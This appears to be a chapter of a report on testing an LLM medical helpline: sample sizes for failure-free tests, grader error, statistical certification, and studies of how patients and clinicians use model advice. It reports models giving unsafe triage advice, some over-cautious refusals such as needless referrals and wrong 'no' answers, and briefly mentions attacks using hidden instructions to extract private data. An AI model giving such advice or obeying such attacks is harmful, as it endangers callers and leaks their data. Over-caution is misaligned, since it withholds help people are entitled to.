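The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, when p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p. For a miss rate of 0.25%, the exact formula gives 1,197 emergencies. If the helpline handles that many independent emergencies without a miss, its operator can claim with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 0.25%. For 99% confidence, it would need to handle 1,840 without a miss.

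The 95% means that a service at the limit, or worse, has at most a 5% chance of passing the test. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) describes such a result as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the claim is true. This slightly overstates the result, because the chance that the claim is true also depends on what people submit for testing. If a company tested 100 versions that all missed 0.25% of emergencies, about five would pass, and the claim would be false for all of them.

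| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free tests needed (95%) | SIL with this upper limit | Time to collect them in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | SIL 2, per demand | 27 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | SIL 3, per demand | 9 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | SIL 4, per demand | 7.5 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | SIL 1, per hour | 34 years |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | SIL 2, per hour | 342 years |
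| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | SIL 3, per hour | 3,420 years |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | SIL 4, per hour | 34,200 years |

In the first three rows a test is one emergency, and the times assume the helpline's 4,000 emergencies a year. In the other rows a test is one hour of operation. The SIL labels in the first three rows don't apply to the helpline, because they are for functions needed no more than once a year. The helpline's SIL 1 limit is one miss in about 46,000 emergencies, and it would take about 137,000 emergencies without a miss to support a claim of meeting it.

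### What one miss does to the number

If the helpline misses one of the 1,197 emergencies in the test, the result only rules out miss rates above about 0.40%. To support a claim that the miss rate is at most 0.25%, the test has to include 1,896 emergencies if the helpline misses one, or 2,517 if it misses two.

The team has to set these numbers in advance. Suppose it plans for 1,197 tests, sees one miss, and carries on to 1,896 in the hope of seeing no more. A service that misses exactly 0.25% now has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%. The chance would rise further if the team extended the test after every miss.

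A short test can also fail a good service. One that misses 0.1% of emergencies, well within the limit, would get through 1,197 without a miss only 30% of the time. A test of 6,785 emergencies that allows up to 10 misses is just as strict with bad services and would pass this good one about 92% of the time. A deployer that wants a fair chance of passing should plan to test several thousand cases.

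Testing a claim takes still more cases if the claim has separate parts. The helpline allowed 0.1% for wrong advice alone, and supporting that limit takes 2,995 clean cases. To claim a limit of 0.25% separately for heart attacks, strokes and four other kinds of emergency, it would need 1,197 clean cases of each, or 7,182 altogether.

### Why testing can't show very low rates

Aviation requires failure rates so low that the formula gives impractically long test times. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy would take more than 1.1 million years, on average, to produce a single failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

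Developers who fix each bug they find and extrapolate the improvement can still face an impractical amount of testing. In one set of data that Butler and Finelli used, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing. The improvement slows because frequent faults show up early and the rare ones remain.

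Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive inputs infrequently in service but that testers can run quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to the same target would take 1,900 years for a system that receives one input a minute, and 16 days for one that receives one a month. They warned that systems with infrequent inputs usually take longer to process each one, and that checking an answer may take longer than producing it.

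The helpline is fairly close to this exception, since it gets only about 11 emergencies a day and a deployer can run many test conversations at once. The 137,000 cases for SIL 1 would take less than half a day to run at 30 seconds each, 100 at a time. But a clinician who spent two minutes marking each one would need nearly three working years. Finding the cases would be harder still, because the helpline would take 34 years to receive that many real emergencies.

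Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, noticed the same shift when they looked back at their 1993 paper. Fast, cheap computers had made very long simulated tests possible, so the doubt was now whether the test equipment and the marking could be trusted. They still thought that the makers of some systems could not show before use that the requirements were met. In their example, a planned British nuclear reactor, the protection system must fail on no more than one demand in a billion.

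How low a failure rate a developer can claim depends on the system, the evidence and the money available for testing. Engineers often cite the 1993 paper for a fixed limit of around one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, but Littlewood and Strigini say they never set one, and that it would be absurd to apply the same limit to every system. On that view, the helpline's 0.25% is an ordinary testing problem, and a large service with unusually good records might be able to show SIL 1. Counting conversations will not show that an LLM meets SIL 3's per-hour limit.

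According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating software at SIL 4, although another part of the standard describes demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way as very difficult. Ladkin and Littlewood add that the standard sets a failure rate for the safety function but doesn't require anyone to show that the software meets its share of that rate. They knew of very few cases in which anyone had shown this.

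### What other evidence can add

Engineers have proposed several ways to justify claiming a lower failure rate than testing alone supports. These methods are much less useful for an LLM than for conventional software, though some are useful for the system around it.

**Design diversity.** Voting between several versions of a program helps most when they fail independently, but Butler and Finelli argued that nobody can test for independence at very low failure rates. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in 10 million. Testers could run the system for 100 years, probably see no joint failure, and wrongly conclude that the versions are independent. In the best-known experiment, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. LLMs also tend to share their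 errors, as the comparison of more than 350 models showed. But the helpline needs a failure rate of only 0.25%, which is high enough to measure by testing the LLM and the checker together, so it doesn't have to multiply their separate rates.

**Prior evidence.** A careful design and a formal proof can justify some confidence that a small program contains no faults. Littlewood and Strigini call this confidence the probability of perfection. Suppose an LLM controls a chemical process and lets the pressure get too high in 1% of batches, while engineers are 99% sure that the logic of the conventional relief valve is perfect. Even if a faulty valve always stayed shut, the chance of a dangerous failure in any one batch would be at most 1% of 1%, or one in 10,000, leaving aside worn parts and assuming that the doubts about the LLM and the valve are unrelated. Engineers can't have the same confidence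 that the LLM is perfect, because it is known to err. Nor can they have it in the helpline's list of danger phrases, which may be incomplete even if its code is perfect.

Assessors should also be wary of placing great confidence in expert analysis. Strigini (2025) observes in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that the expensive analyses behind claims that accidents are very improbable are often wrong.

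**Operating experience.** A long record of use without failure counts as evidence only if future use will resemble past use. Ladkin and Littlewood discuss a client who has 100 million failure-free hours for an operating system and wants to use it at SIL 3. Between start-up and shutdown, the system receives a long sequence of inputs that has probably never occurred before and never will again, so the record doesn't show how it will respond to the next sequence. The same is true of conversations with a language model. Success with earlier versions helps a little. If six versions of the assistant in a row had met the limit and we knew nothing else, a standard rule of probability would put the chance that the seventh also meets it at 7 in 8.

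Bishop's *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* starts from the same problem, that testing can't demonstrate failure rates as low as avionics needs. As Ladkin and Littlewood summarise it, Bishop proposes also counting the outside measures that keep a failure from becoming an accident, and the corrections developers make once failures appear in service. The helpline's assumption that one miss in ten causes serious harm already accounts for outside measures. Counting on corrections is riskier with an LLM, because an instruction that fixes the answer to one phrase may change the answers to others.

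### Four assumptions behind the number

The figure of 1,197 is only as good as the assumptions behind the formula.

#### The test cases come from real use

Ladkin and Littlewood insist that test inputs must have the same distribution as the inputs in service, not just a similar one. Their example is software with a hidden maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. That combination never appears in the developer's records, but a new customer's equipment occasionally produces it, and each time the safety function stops working.

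An LLM can fail the same way after a more ordinary change. Suppose the helpline's assistant misses 0.05% of clearly described emergencies and 2% of oddly described ones. If one emergency in ten is oddly described, it misses 0.245% overall and just meets the limit. If a new group of callers raises that share to one in five, it misses 0.44%, even though the software hasn't changed.

Collecting the emergencies is also difficult. A deployer might take old messages that nurses had marked as urgent, but this leaves out the emergencies that the nurses failed to recognise, which may well be the ones the LLM misses too. To include them, someone has to find out what happened to a random sample of callers afterwards.

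#### The tests are independent

Real emergencies are scarce, and having an LLM reword them may not add independent tests. If a deployer takes 60 emergencies and has each one reworded 20 times, the resulting 1,200 messages would support a limit of 0.25% on the failure rate only if they were independent. If the assistant instead gets all 20 versions of a case right or all 20 wrong, the deployer has only 60 independent tests, which support a limit of 4.9%. Delays can also cluster, so sending every test message on one quiet night gives little evidence about delays on a busy evening.

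Each test also has to start from the same known state. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) explains that the method suits protection software that resets after each use, and that everything the software receives between two resets counts as one input. For the helpline, one test is therefore a whole conversation. An assistant that remembers callers from earlier conversations doesn't fully reset, so its deployer would have to include that history in the test.

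#### The system doesn't change

The 1,197 passes must all come from the same version of the model, its instructions, the checker and everything else that can affect a reply. Strictly speaking, the count goes back to zero if any of these changes. The helpline would need 109 days to receive 1,197 emergencies in service, so it would never finish the count if the provider updated the model every three months. The helpline therefore has to do most of its testing offline and, if possible, on a frozen version of the model.

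The system may also depend on something that nobody has listed. Ladkin and Littlewood describe software whose developer had deliberately avoided using GPS signals and was certain that the software didn't use them. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly.

#### The marking is right

The formula assumes that testers notice every failure and never record one that didn't happen. This is fairly easy with a pressure valve, which either opens in time or doesn't. Judging free-text medical advice takes a clinician, and clinicians disagree, so most deployers will want an automatic grader for at least part of the work.

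### Correcting for a grader that misses failures

Suppose the helpline tests its LLM without the checker on 4,000 emergencies, and the LLM misses 100 of them, or 2.5%. An automatic grader that overlooks one miss in five would catch 80 of these. If it made no other mistakes, it would report a miss rate of 2%.

Graders also raise false alarms. If this one wrongly fails 1% of the 3,900 good replies, it adds 39 to the reported total, which becomes 119, or almost 3%. The two errors happen to partly cancel out in this example.

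Experts can correct both errors without reading everything:

1. They read all 119 replies that the grader failed and confirm 80 real misses.
2. They read a random quarter of the 3,881 that it passed, which is about 970, and find 5 misses.
3. They multiply the 5 by 4, because they read a quarter, and estimate that 20 misses got past the grader.
4. They add the 80 and the 20 and get 100, the true number.

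They have read about 1,090 replies instead of 4,000. In practice they wouldn't find exactly 5 misses. A count of 5 is consistent with about 6 to 47 misses among all the replies the grader passed, so the estimate should be a range, from about 2.2% to 3.2%.

This method works much less well near the helpline's limit. Suppose the complete service misses 10 of the 4,000 emergencies, which is exactly the 0.25% limit, and the grader flags 8 of them but passes the other 2. More than half the time, experts who read a quarter of the passed replies will find neither. Even when they find none, there could still be about 12 hidden misses. Added to the 8 confirmed misses, that would make 20, twice the limit. To support a 0.25% claim, experts would have to read nearly all the passed replies.

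Another way is to measure the grader on a separate set of replies that experts already know to be wrong. If it misses 40 out of 200, the helpline can compensate by running 1,497 emergencies instead of 1,197, since the grader will catch only four-fifths of any failures. But the known failures probably come from older versions of the service. A grader that catches those may do worse on the stranger failures that remain, as a checker may when the LLM improves.

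### Running the same message many times

Because an LLM can reply differently to the same message, passing one test doesn't show that a message is safe. Suppose that 10 messages out of 1,000 fail in 30% of runs and the others never fail. A tester who runs each message once will see about 3 failures and mistake the other 7 or so dangerous messages for safe ones. If the tester runs each message ten times, each dangerous one has a 97% chance of failing at least once, so the tester will probably find nearly all of them.

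A worst-of-k score counts a message as failed if any of its k runs fails. In this example, the worst-of-10 score is about 1%. A second service in which every message fails in 0.3% of runs would have the same average but a worst-of-10 score of about 3%. Engineers could look for something wrong in the first service's handful of failing messages. The second service has no particular phrase to repair, and running the model several times might help more.

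The average is the better measure of risk to callers, because a caller normally gets one reply. The worst-of-k score shows how many kinds of message can get a bad reply. It can only rise as k grows, so a deployer that reports it must also report k.

Running the same test cases repeatedly doesn't replace testing new ones. If 120 messages each pass ten times, that makes 1,200 passes, but if failures depend mostly on a message's phrasing, the results only support a claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 2.5%. Repetition is more useful for confirming a repair. If a phrase used to fail in 3% of runs, engineers need 99 runs without a failure before they can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate has fallen.

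### Statistical certification with Lumos

Lumos, the language that Chaudhary and colleagues designed for requirements with a probability, automates this kind of sampling. On the helpline, the linked items in its graph of possible prompts could be illnesses, symptoms, ways of describing them and distracting remarks such as "it's probably indigestion". A link would join "someone sitting on me" to heart attack. A program would then do the following:

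1. Draw an illness at random, with weights that reflect how often callers have it.
2. Follow the links to draw a description and perhaps a distraction, and put them into a message.
3. Send the message to the assistant and pass the reply to a judge, which can be a simple rule, a classifier or another LLM.
4. Record a pass or a fail, and repeat from a fresh start until it has the chosen number of results.
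5. Calculate a range for the true pass rate, usually by the Clopper–Pearson method, which statisticians have used since 1934.

The program can also generate whole conversations. In one of Chaudhary and colleagues' examples, the conversation contains three related harmful questions, and the model passes only if all three replies are safe.

The range comes with a 95% guarantee, but only for the messages that the program can produce, with those weights, and for the model and settings that the tester used. This is much narrower than a guarantee that the model is safe. It doesn't cover phrases missing from the graph or later versions of the model. The judge must also behave the same way throughout and keep no memory between runs, and if it is often wrong, the result will be wrong too. Chaudhary and colleagues treat building a flawless judge as a separate, unsolved problem.

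Lumos also normally gives a two-sided range, with half of the 5% on each side. The helpline would need to handle 1,474 emergencies without a miss to bring the top of that range down to 0.25%.

The driving results show how much the specification matters. Chaudhary and colleagues tested two small models from 2023 and 2024 on simulated road scenes, with 200 samples for each task. They call Qwen2-VL's high failure rate for right turns in the rain a critical safety risk. The test asked "Is a right turn possible?" and in these scenes it always was, so every failure was excessive caution, and a model that always said yes would have scored 100%. The braking results are more worrying because that test mixed clear roads with blocked ones. Llava got between 19% and 30% of answers right in clear weather, and in one case it described the road as clear with a barrier in plain view. Even a perfect score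 on 200 samples would be consistent with a true failure rate of about 1.8%.

The privacy test began with one reply per prompt at the models' default settings. The probability of keeping an email address private ranged from 94% to 99% for both models. The test then used Beaver, a tool that bounds the probability of a leak over every reply the model could give to a prompt. On average, the range for Qwen-3 fell to 52%–76%. Default settings often rule out less probable words, which may explain much of the difference. Taking more replies at those settings would not have revealed it, so a deployer should test the settings it will use and treat a change of settings as a new version.

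### Why nobody can prove it for every message

For a small neural network, engineers can sometimes prove that no input within a certain range will produce a bad output. They do this by calculating, layer by layer, upper and lower limits on the values the network computes. According to Chaudhary and colleagues, this doesn't work for modern language models because the calculation doesn't scale to networks of that size, and the limits become so loose that they no longer exclude anything. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which providers of proprietary models don't give.

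Testing every message isn't possible either, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁵⁰ different messages of 50 tokens. Even with unlimited computing power, testers would need a precise definition of "all messages that describe a heart attack", which nobody has.

The statement would probably also be false. Chaudhary and colleagues expect some failures in such an enormous range of inputs, so they ask how often a model fails instead of whether it ever does.

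Beaver comes closest to a proof, but it handles only one prompt at a time, and only rules that, once broken, stay broken however the reply continues, such as "never advise waiting". It can't handle "mention an ambulance", because a reply that hasn't mentioned one yet still might.

### Looking for failures and estimating their rate

Adversarial testers try to make the system fail, for example with misspellings, hidden instructions or a long, rambling story that mentions chest pain near the end. Because they choose messages they expect to cause trouble, 30 failures in 500 attempts wouldn't mean that the service fails 6% of callers. Bensalem and colleagues cite a security benchmark on which attacks succeeded more than 84% of the time. That is a good reason to limit what an agent can do, but it doesn't show how often the agent would fail people who weren't attacking it.

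Random sampling has the opposite weakness, because it can miss rare faults. Suppose one emergency in 100,000 contains a phrase that the assistant always gets wrong. A random sample of 1,197 emergencies has about a 1% chance of including one with that phrase, but a tester who thinks of the phrase can find the fault with one test.

Testers can also sample at random from a set of attacks, as Chaudhary and colleagues did when they mixed instructions designed to extract private data. The resulting rate is for that mixture. It doesn't predict how often attacks will succeed in service, because a real attacker doesn't choose at random and can reuse a successful attack.

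A deployer needs both kinds of test and should keep them apart. Engineers should keep a list of the failures that adversarial testers find and rerun it after every change. The random sample should stay hidden from the people who adjust the system. If they see which emergencies it missed and repair those failures, they need 1,197 new emergencies for the next test, because the service would probably pass on the old ones even if it handled new callers no better than before.

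## Testing the model together with the people who use it

A deployer needs to test the model together with the people who use it, because the tests described so far only send the assistant a message and mark its reply. On the invented helpline, a caller also has to describe the symptoms, read the reply and act on it. The helpline allowed three of its ten permitted misses a year for misunderstandings, or 0.075% of its 4,000 emergencies. But researchers who have tested medical LLMs with real people have seen people using the model score tens of percentage points lower than the model alone.

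### Members of the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a study, run between August and October 2024, in which 1,298 British adults were asked to imagine themselves at home in medical scenarios. The ten scenarios included a bleed around the brain and a common cold. Participants chose one of five actions, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

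The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three LLMs or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or the NHS website. Each group produced 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, working alone | Named one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right action, working alone |
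|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

People using the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of responses and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often and named a relevant condition more often.

Information was lost both when people described the scenario to the models and when they used the models' replies. Out of 100 cases, the models named a relevant condition in about 95 when they had the whole scenario, but in only about 69 when a person described it to them. At most about 34 of the participants' final answers included one. So about 26 cases failed at the first step and at least another 34 at the second. These counts are approximate, because some people may have named a condition that the model never mentioned.

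Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to find out why. In 16 of them, the first message left out information the model needed, and only seven of those people added symptoms later. Some asked narrow questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?", and got narrow answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were right. Of the conditions that participants then listed, 38.7% were right, so they chose among the suggestions barely better than at random.

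The advice was also inconsistent. Two people described symptoms of the bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

For triage, the action matters more than the diagnosis, and the gap was smaller for actions. The models alone chose the right action only 56.3% of the time on average, so even with perfect communication, the chosen action would have been wrong in nearly half of cases. A helpline could also prevent some communication errors by having the assistant ask the questions and send one approved instruction instead of two possible illnesses, but it would have to test that design with people too.

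All three models are now old, and Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to score higher on medical benchmarks, but they think it's unclear whether real users would benefit. The participants also weren't ill. A real caller knows their own symptoms better than someone reading about them, but may be too frightened to describe them well.

Tests without real users would not have predicted these results. On exam questions about the same conditions, models sometimes scored above 80% where the people using them scored below 20%. The researchers also replaced the participants with an LLM playing the patient. These simulated patients chose the right action 57.3% of the time, and in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten were right or all ten were wrong. Their scores only weakly predicted real people's choice of action, and did not predict real people's success in naming conditions.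 Generated conversations like those in Lumos can therefore test the assistant's replies, but they can't show what callers will do. Recruiting real people need not be expensive, since the participants received £2.25 each, about £2,900 in total.

### Errors in the answers themselves

Tests of answers alone are still useful here, because they show what kinds of error a user or reviewer would have to catch.

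OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which gives health advice to the public, in January 2026. Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York medical school, published an evaluation of it in February. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) calls it the first independent evaluation of the tool. According to University of Nebraska Medical Center's *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, the researchers used 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 versions, which produced 960 responses. The tool under-triaged 52% of the emergencies, including cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) reports that it did recognise classic emergencies such as stroke and severe allergic reactions.

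DHInsights (2026) adds that the tool sent about 65% of the non-urgent cases to a doctor. It was therefore too relaxed about emergencies and too cautious about minor complaints. (Two of the summaries also give figures of 48% for emergencies and 35% for non-urgent cases as if they were error rates. They are probably the shares the tool got right, since they are what remains after the 52% and the 65%.)

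In one case, the tool's explanation described the signs of early respiratory failure, but its advice was to wait. A reviewer who skimmed the explanation might well have approved the reply. The tool was also much more likely to give less urgent advice when a case played down the symptoms (odds ratio 11.7). If 10% of plainly described cases got advice that was not urgent enough, that ratio would raise the share to about 57%. The helpline's testers should expect a similar shift when a caller adds "it's probably indigestion".

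This is strong evidence that a product released in 2026 could miss emergencies, but weak evidence of how often it missed them in use. The researchers designed the cases as a stress test, and 16 versions of one case aren't independent tests. OpenAI may also have changed the tool since.

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark that separates two kinds of harmful advice. An error of commission recommends something harmful, and an error of omission leaves out something the patient needs. They took 100 real questions that doctors had sent to specialists, disguised the patients' identities and wrote 1,000 variants. Physicians, most of them specialists, rated 4,249 possible actions. In one case, a cancer patient who had had a severe reaction to a drug wanted to continue taking it. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to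 an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised a cautious repeat infusion, which would be an error of commission.

For the 2026 update, the researchers tested 20 recent LLMs and four clinical tools that search medical references before answering. Depending on the system, following the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. This matters for human review because a reply with an omission may contain no wrong sentences, so a nurse checking it has to work out what is missing.

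The benchmark probably makes omissions look somewhat more common than they are. Its automatic grader often counted an action as missing if the model's response only implied it, and many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up. On the other hand, Wu and colleagues counted an error as severe only if all three raters judged it severe.

### Clinicians using LLMs

Doctors also fail to use some of the good advice LLMs give them. In April 2026, Wu and colleagues gave 101 American generalist physicians six of the benchmark cases each. For two cases the physicians could use only conventional resources, for two they had GPT-5.4, and for two they could use anything they liked. They wrote better plans with AI than without it, but still scored below many of the models working alone. Those who used GPT-5.4 sent it an average of 1.8 messages per case and often left its good recommendations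 out of their plans. If they had added all of its recommendations, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they wrote and GPT-5.4's advice alone.

So the gap between a model and its users persisted with a much newer model and expert users. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, which rewards complete plans, because a physician may leave routine advice out of a written plan and still give it to the patient.

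#### The Penda Health studies

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, had an LLM check its clinicians' work. Its tool, AI Consult, used GPT-4o to read the notes during a visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians had to acknowledge a red alert but could then ignore it. Penda randomly gave half its clinicians the tool, and *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared the two groups across 39,849 visits from January to April 2025. Independent physicians rated a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which had involved the tool.

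Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The reported numbers imply that diagnostic errors still occurred in roughly 29% of visits with the tool, compared with 35% without it. The raters judged the care from the notes, and better notes can make the same care look better. OpenAI paid for the study, helped to analyse it and selected the raters.

Much of the benefit depended on how Penda introduced the tool. In the first month, clinicians who saw the alerts left almost as many serious problems uncorrected as those who didn't. Some were writing their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine. The alerts also arrived late when many clinicians used the system at once, which tests before the launch had not revealed. Penda sped up the software, coached its staff to write notes during the visit, and told clinicians how they compared with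 their colleagues at resolving red alerts. The gap between the groups then widened.

It's less clear that patients got better. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a randomised trial at Penda with a newer release of GPT-4o, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated an effect of between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

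The trial produced no sign that the tool harmed anyone, but it was too small to rule out rare harms. The researchers estimated that detecting modest differences in events such as hospital admissions and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients.

Agweyu and colleagues also had experts review 1,000 red alerts. The experts considered 91.8% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the clinician's response unjustified in 71.6% of cases. A correct warning may therefore fail to change a trained person's decision, even when it interrupts them.

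### Doctors given wrong advice

At Penda, clinicians often ignored good advice. The opposite mistake, following bad advice, is usually called automation bias. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Trust or Verify*, planned a randomised trial in Pakistan to measure it. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

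The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. Their first-choice diagnoses were right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

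If the 76.1% covers all six cases, and the group given flawed advice did as well as the others on the three cases with good advice, it was right in only about 62% of the cases with planted errors. This is the trial's closest estimate of how often doctors catch errors. It's a rough figure from 22 people, some of whom may not have read the bad advice.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial of a possible remedy, with 72 physicians with AI training and a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. Again, three of the six recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the physicians saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a score and a coloured light showing how accurate three other kinds of LLM had rated the recommendation. The physicians with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others.

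The remedy may work less well on errors that a model makes by itself. Three other LLMs can probably spot an error that a researcher has inserted, but when the error is the model's own, they may make the same mistake and show a green light. Still, Wu and colleagues found that having a model review a different model's answer worked 2.6 percentage points better than having it review its own, so a second model can help somewhat.

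### When human review counts as a safeguard

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and the easiest way to appear to comply is to assign someone, such as a nurse, to review the system's output. EASA warned in a 2026 conference paper that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. A deployer that counts a reviewer as a safeguard should be able to show that the reviewer has time, independent information, authority and enough practice.

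The helpline handles about 548 conversations a day, so reviewing them at two minutes each would take 18 hours of nurses' time. No nurse can review a conversation within the 10 seconds allowed for an emergency reply. The nurse would have to read it afterwards and phone the caller if the advice was wrong. Until then, someone having a heart attack might be lying down at home.

Independent information means something other than the LLM's own account. If a caller writes "feels like someone sitting on me" and the nurse sees only "suspected indigestion, advised rest", she has no reason to object. She needs the caller's own words, and preferably a chance to ask a question. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI system when its output is harder to check, and that adding explanations doesn't reliably help and sometimes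 increases trust in wrong answers. Asking the nurse to record her own rating before she sees the LLM's might help more, though it takes longer.

The nurse also needs the authority to overrule the assistant without justifying herself to a manager each time. Penda compared clinicians by how often they resolved red alerts, which made sense for a tool whose alerts were usually right. Judging the nurse that way would be dangerous, because it would reward her for going along with the LLM when her job is to disagree with it.

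Experience helps people catch many more errors, but even experts can't be relied on to catch most of them. *Augmentation or erosion*, another review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 19.8% for inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced ones. The suggestions didn't come from an LLM, so the figures are only a rough guide to how nurses would handle an LLM's text.

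#### What different catch rates would mean

Suppose the helpline's LLM misses 2.5% of emergencies, or 100 a year, and nurses review every conversation in time to prevent harm. The formula for a checker also applies to the nurses.

| Share of misses that nurses catch | Emergencies still missed per year | Overall miss rate | Serious harms per year | LLM miss rate allowed if wrong advice may cause only 0.1% |
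|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.25% | 1 | 1% |
| 70% | 30 | 0.75% | 3 | 0.33% |
| 40% | 60 | 1.5% | 6 | 0.17% |

If nurses catch 90% of the model's errors, the helpline only just stays within its overall limit of 0.25%, as it does with a checker that catches 90%. If they catch 40%, the helpline misses six times as many emergencies as the limit allows. The experiments on planted errors suggest catch rates between about 20% and 60%, so a deployer should assume 90% only if it has measured that rate.

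Reviewers can also introduce errors. If the nurses wrongly downgraded 1% of the 3,900 emergencies the LLM handled correctly, they would create 39 new misses a year. Even if they caught 90% of the LLM's misses, the service would still miss 49 emergencies a year. One precaution is to let nurses make the advice more urgent on their own but require them to speak to the caller before making it less urgent.

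### Why reviewers catch fewer errors when errors are rare

On the helpline, a nurse would find one missed emergency in every 2,000 conversations. If she reviewed 100 per shift, she would see one about every 20 shifts. If a better model missed 0.25% of emergencies, she would see one every 200 shifts, or about once a year.

Several things then tend to lower her catch rate. She is right almost every time she agrees with the assistant, so she learns to agree. Careful checking takes time and nearly always finds nothing, so it is the obvious thing to cut back on when the queue is long. If she does miss an emergency, she may never hear about it. She also gets less practice at recognising the assistant's mistakes and, like an automatic checker, may do worse on the few mistakes that a better model still makes.

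A better model can therefore make the whole service worse. Suppose the LLM's misses fall from 2.5% to 1% of emergencies, but the nurses relax and catch only 70% of those misses instead of 90%. The service would then miss 12 emergencies a year instead of 10. A large enough improvement in the model would outweigh the nurses' decline, but the deployer can't assume this without measuring both.

Wu and colleagues also argue that accurate systems make people less likely to notice errors, though they didn't measure this effect. The experiments with planted errors can't show how large it is, because errors were common in them. Half of the recommendations given to the physicians in Pakistan were wrong, as were 12 of the last 40 suggestions given to the radiologists. Reviewers in a real service would see far fewer errors and might well catch a smaller share of them.

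### Running a combined trial

A combined trial measures the LLM, the callers and the reviewers as one system. For the helpline, it could work as follows.

1. **State the claim and the pass mark.** The claim should be about what callers end up doing, for instance that a caller with heart attack symptoms decides within a minute to call an ambulance.
2. **Recruit people like the real users.** The callers should match the helpline's own callers in age, fluency and reading ability. The nurses should include new staff and people who work nights.
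3. **Let callers use their own words.** Give each one a case to imagine, with irrelevant details mixed in, and don't tell them which symptoms matter.
4. **Make the work realistic.** Nurses should work full shifts with the normal queue, the real software and the usual interruptions. Penda's slow alerts are the kind of fault that a quiet test would miss.
5. **Plant errors.** Use mistakes that the assistant has actually made, and include plenty of omissions. Tell the nurses that errors may occur, but not when or how many.
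6. **Compare with current practice.** Randomly assign some callers to the existing service or, if there is none, to whatever they would otherwise use. Assign nurses to one group or the other, so that they don't carry habits between the two.
7. **Mark the results blind.** The experts who judge each outcome shouldn't know which group it came from.
8. **Count each kind of failure separately.** These include wrong advice, errors that nurses miss, correct advice that they overrule, late replies and callers who misunderstand.

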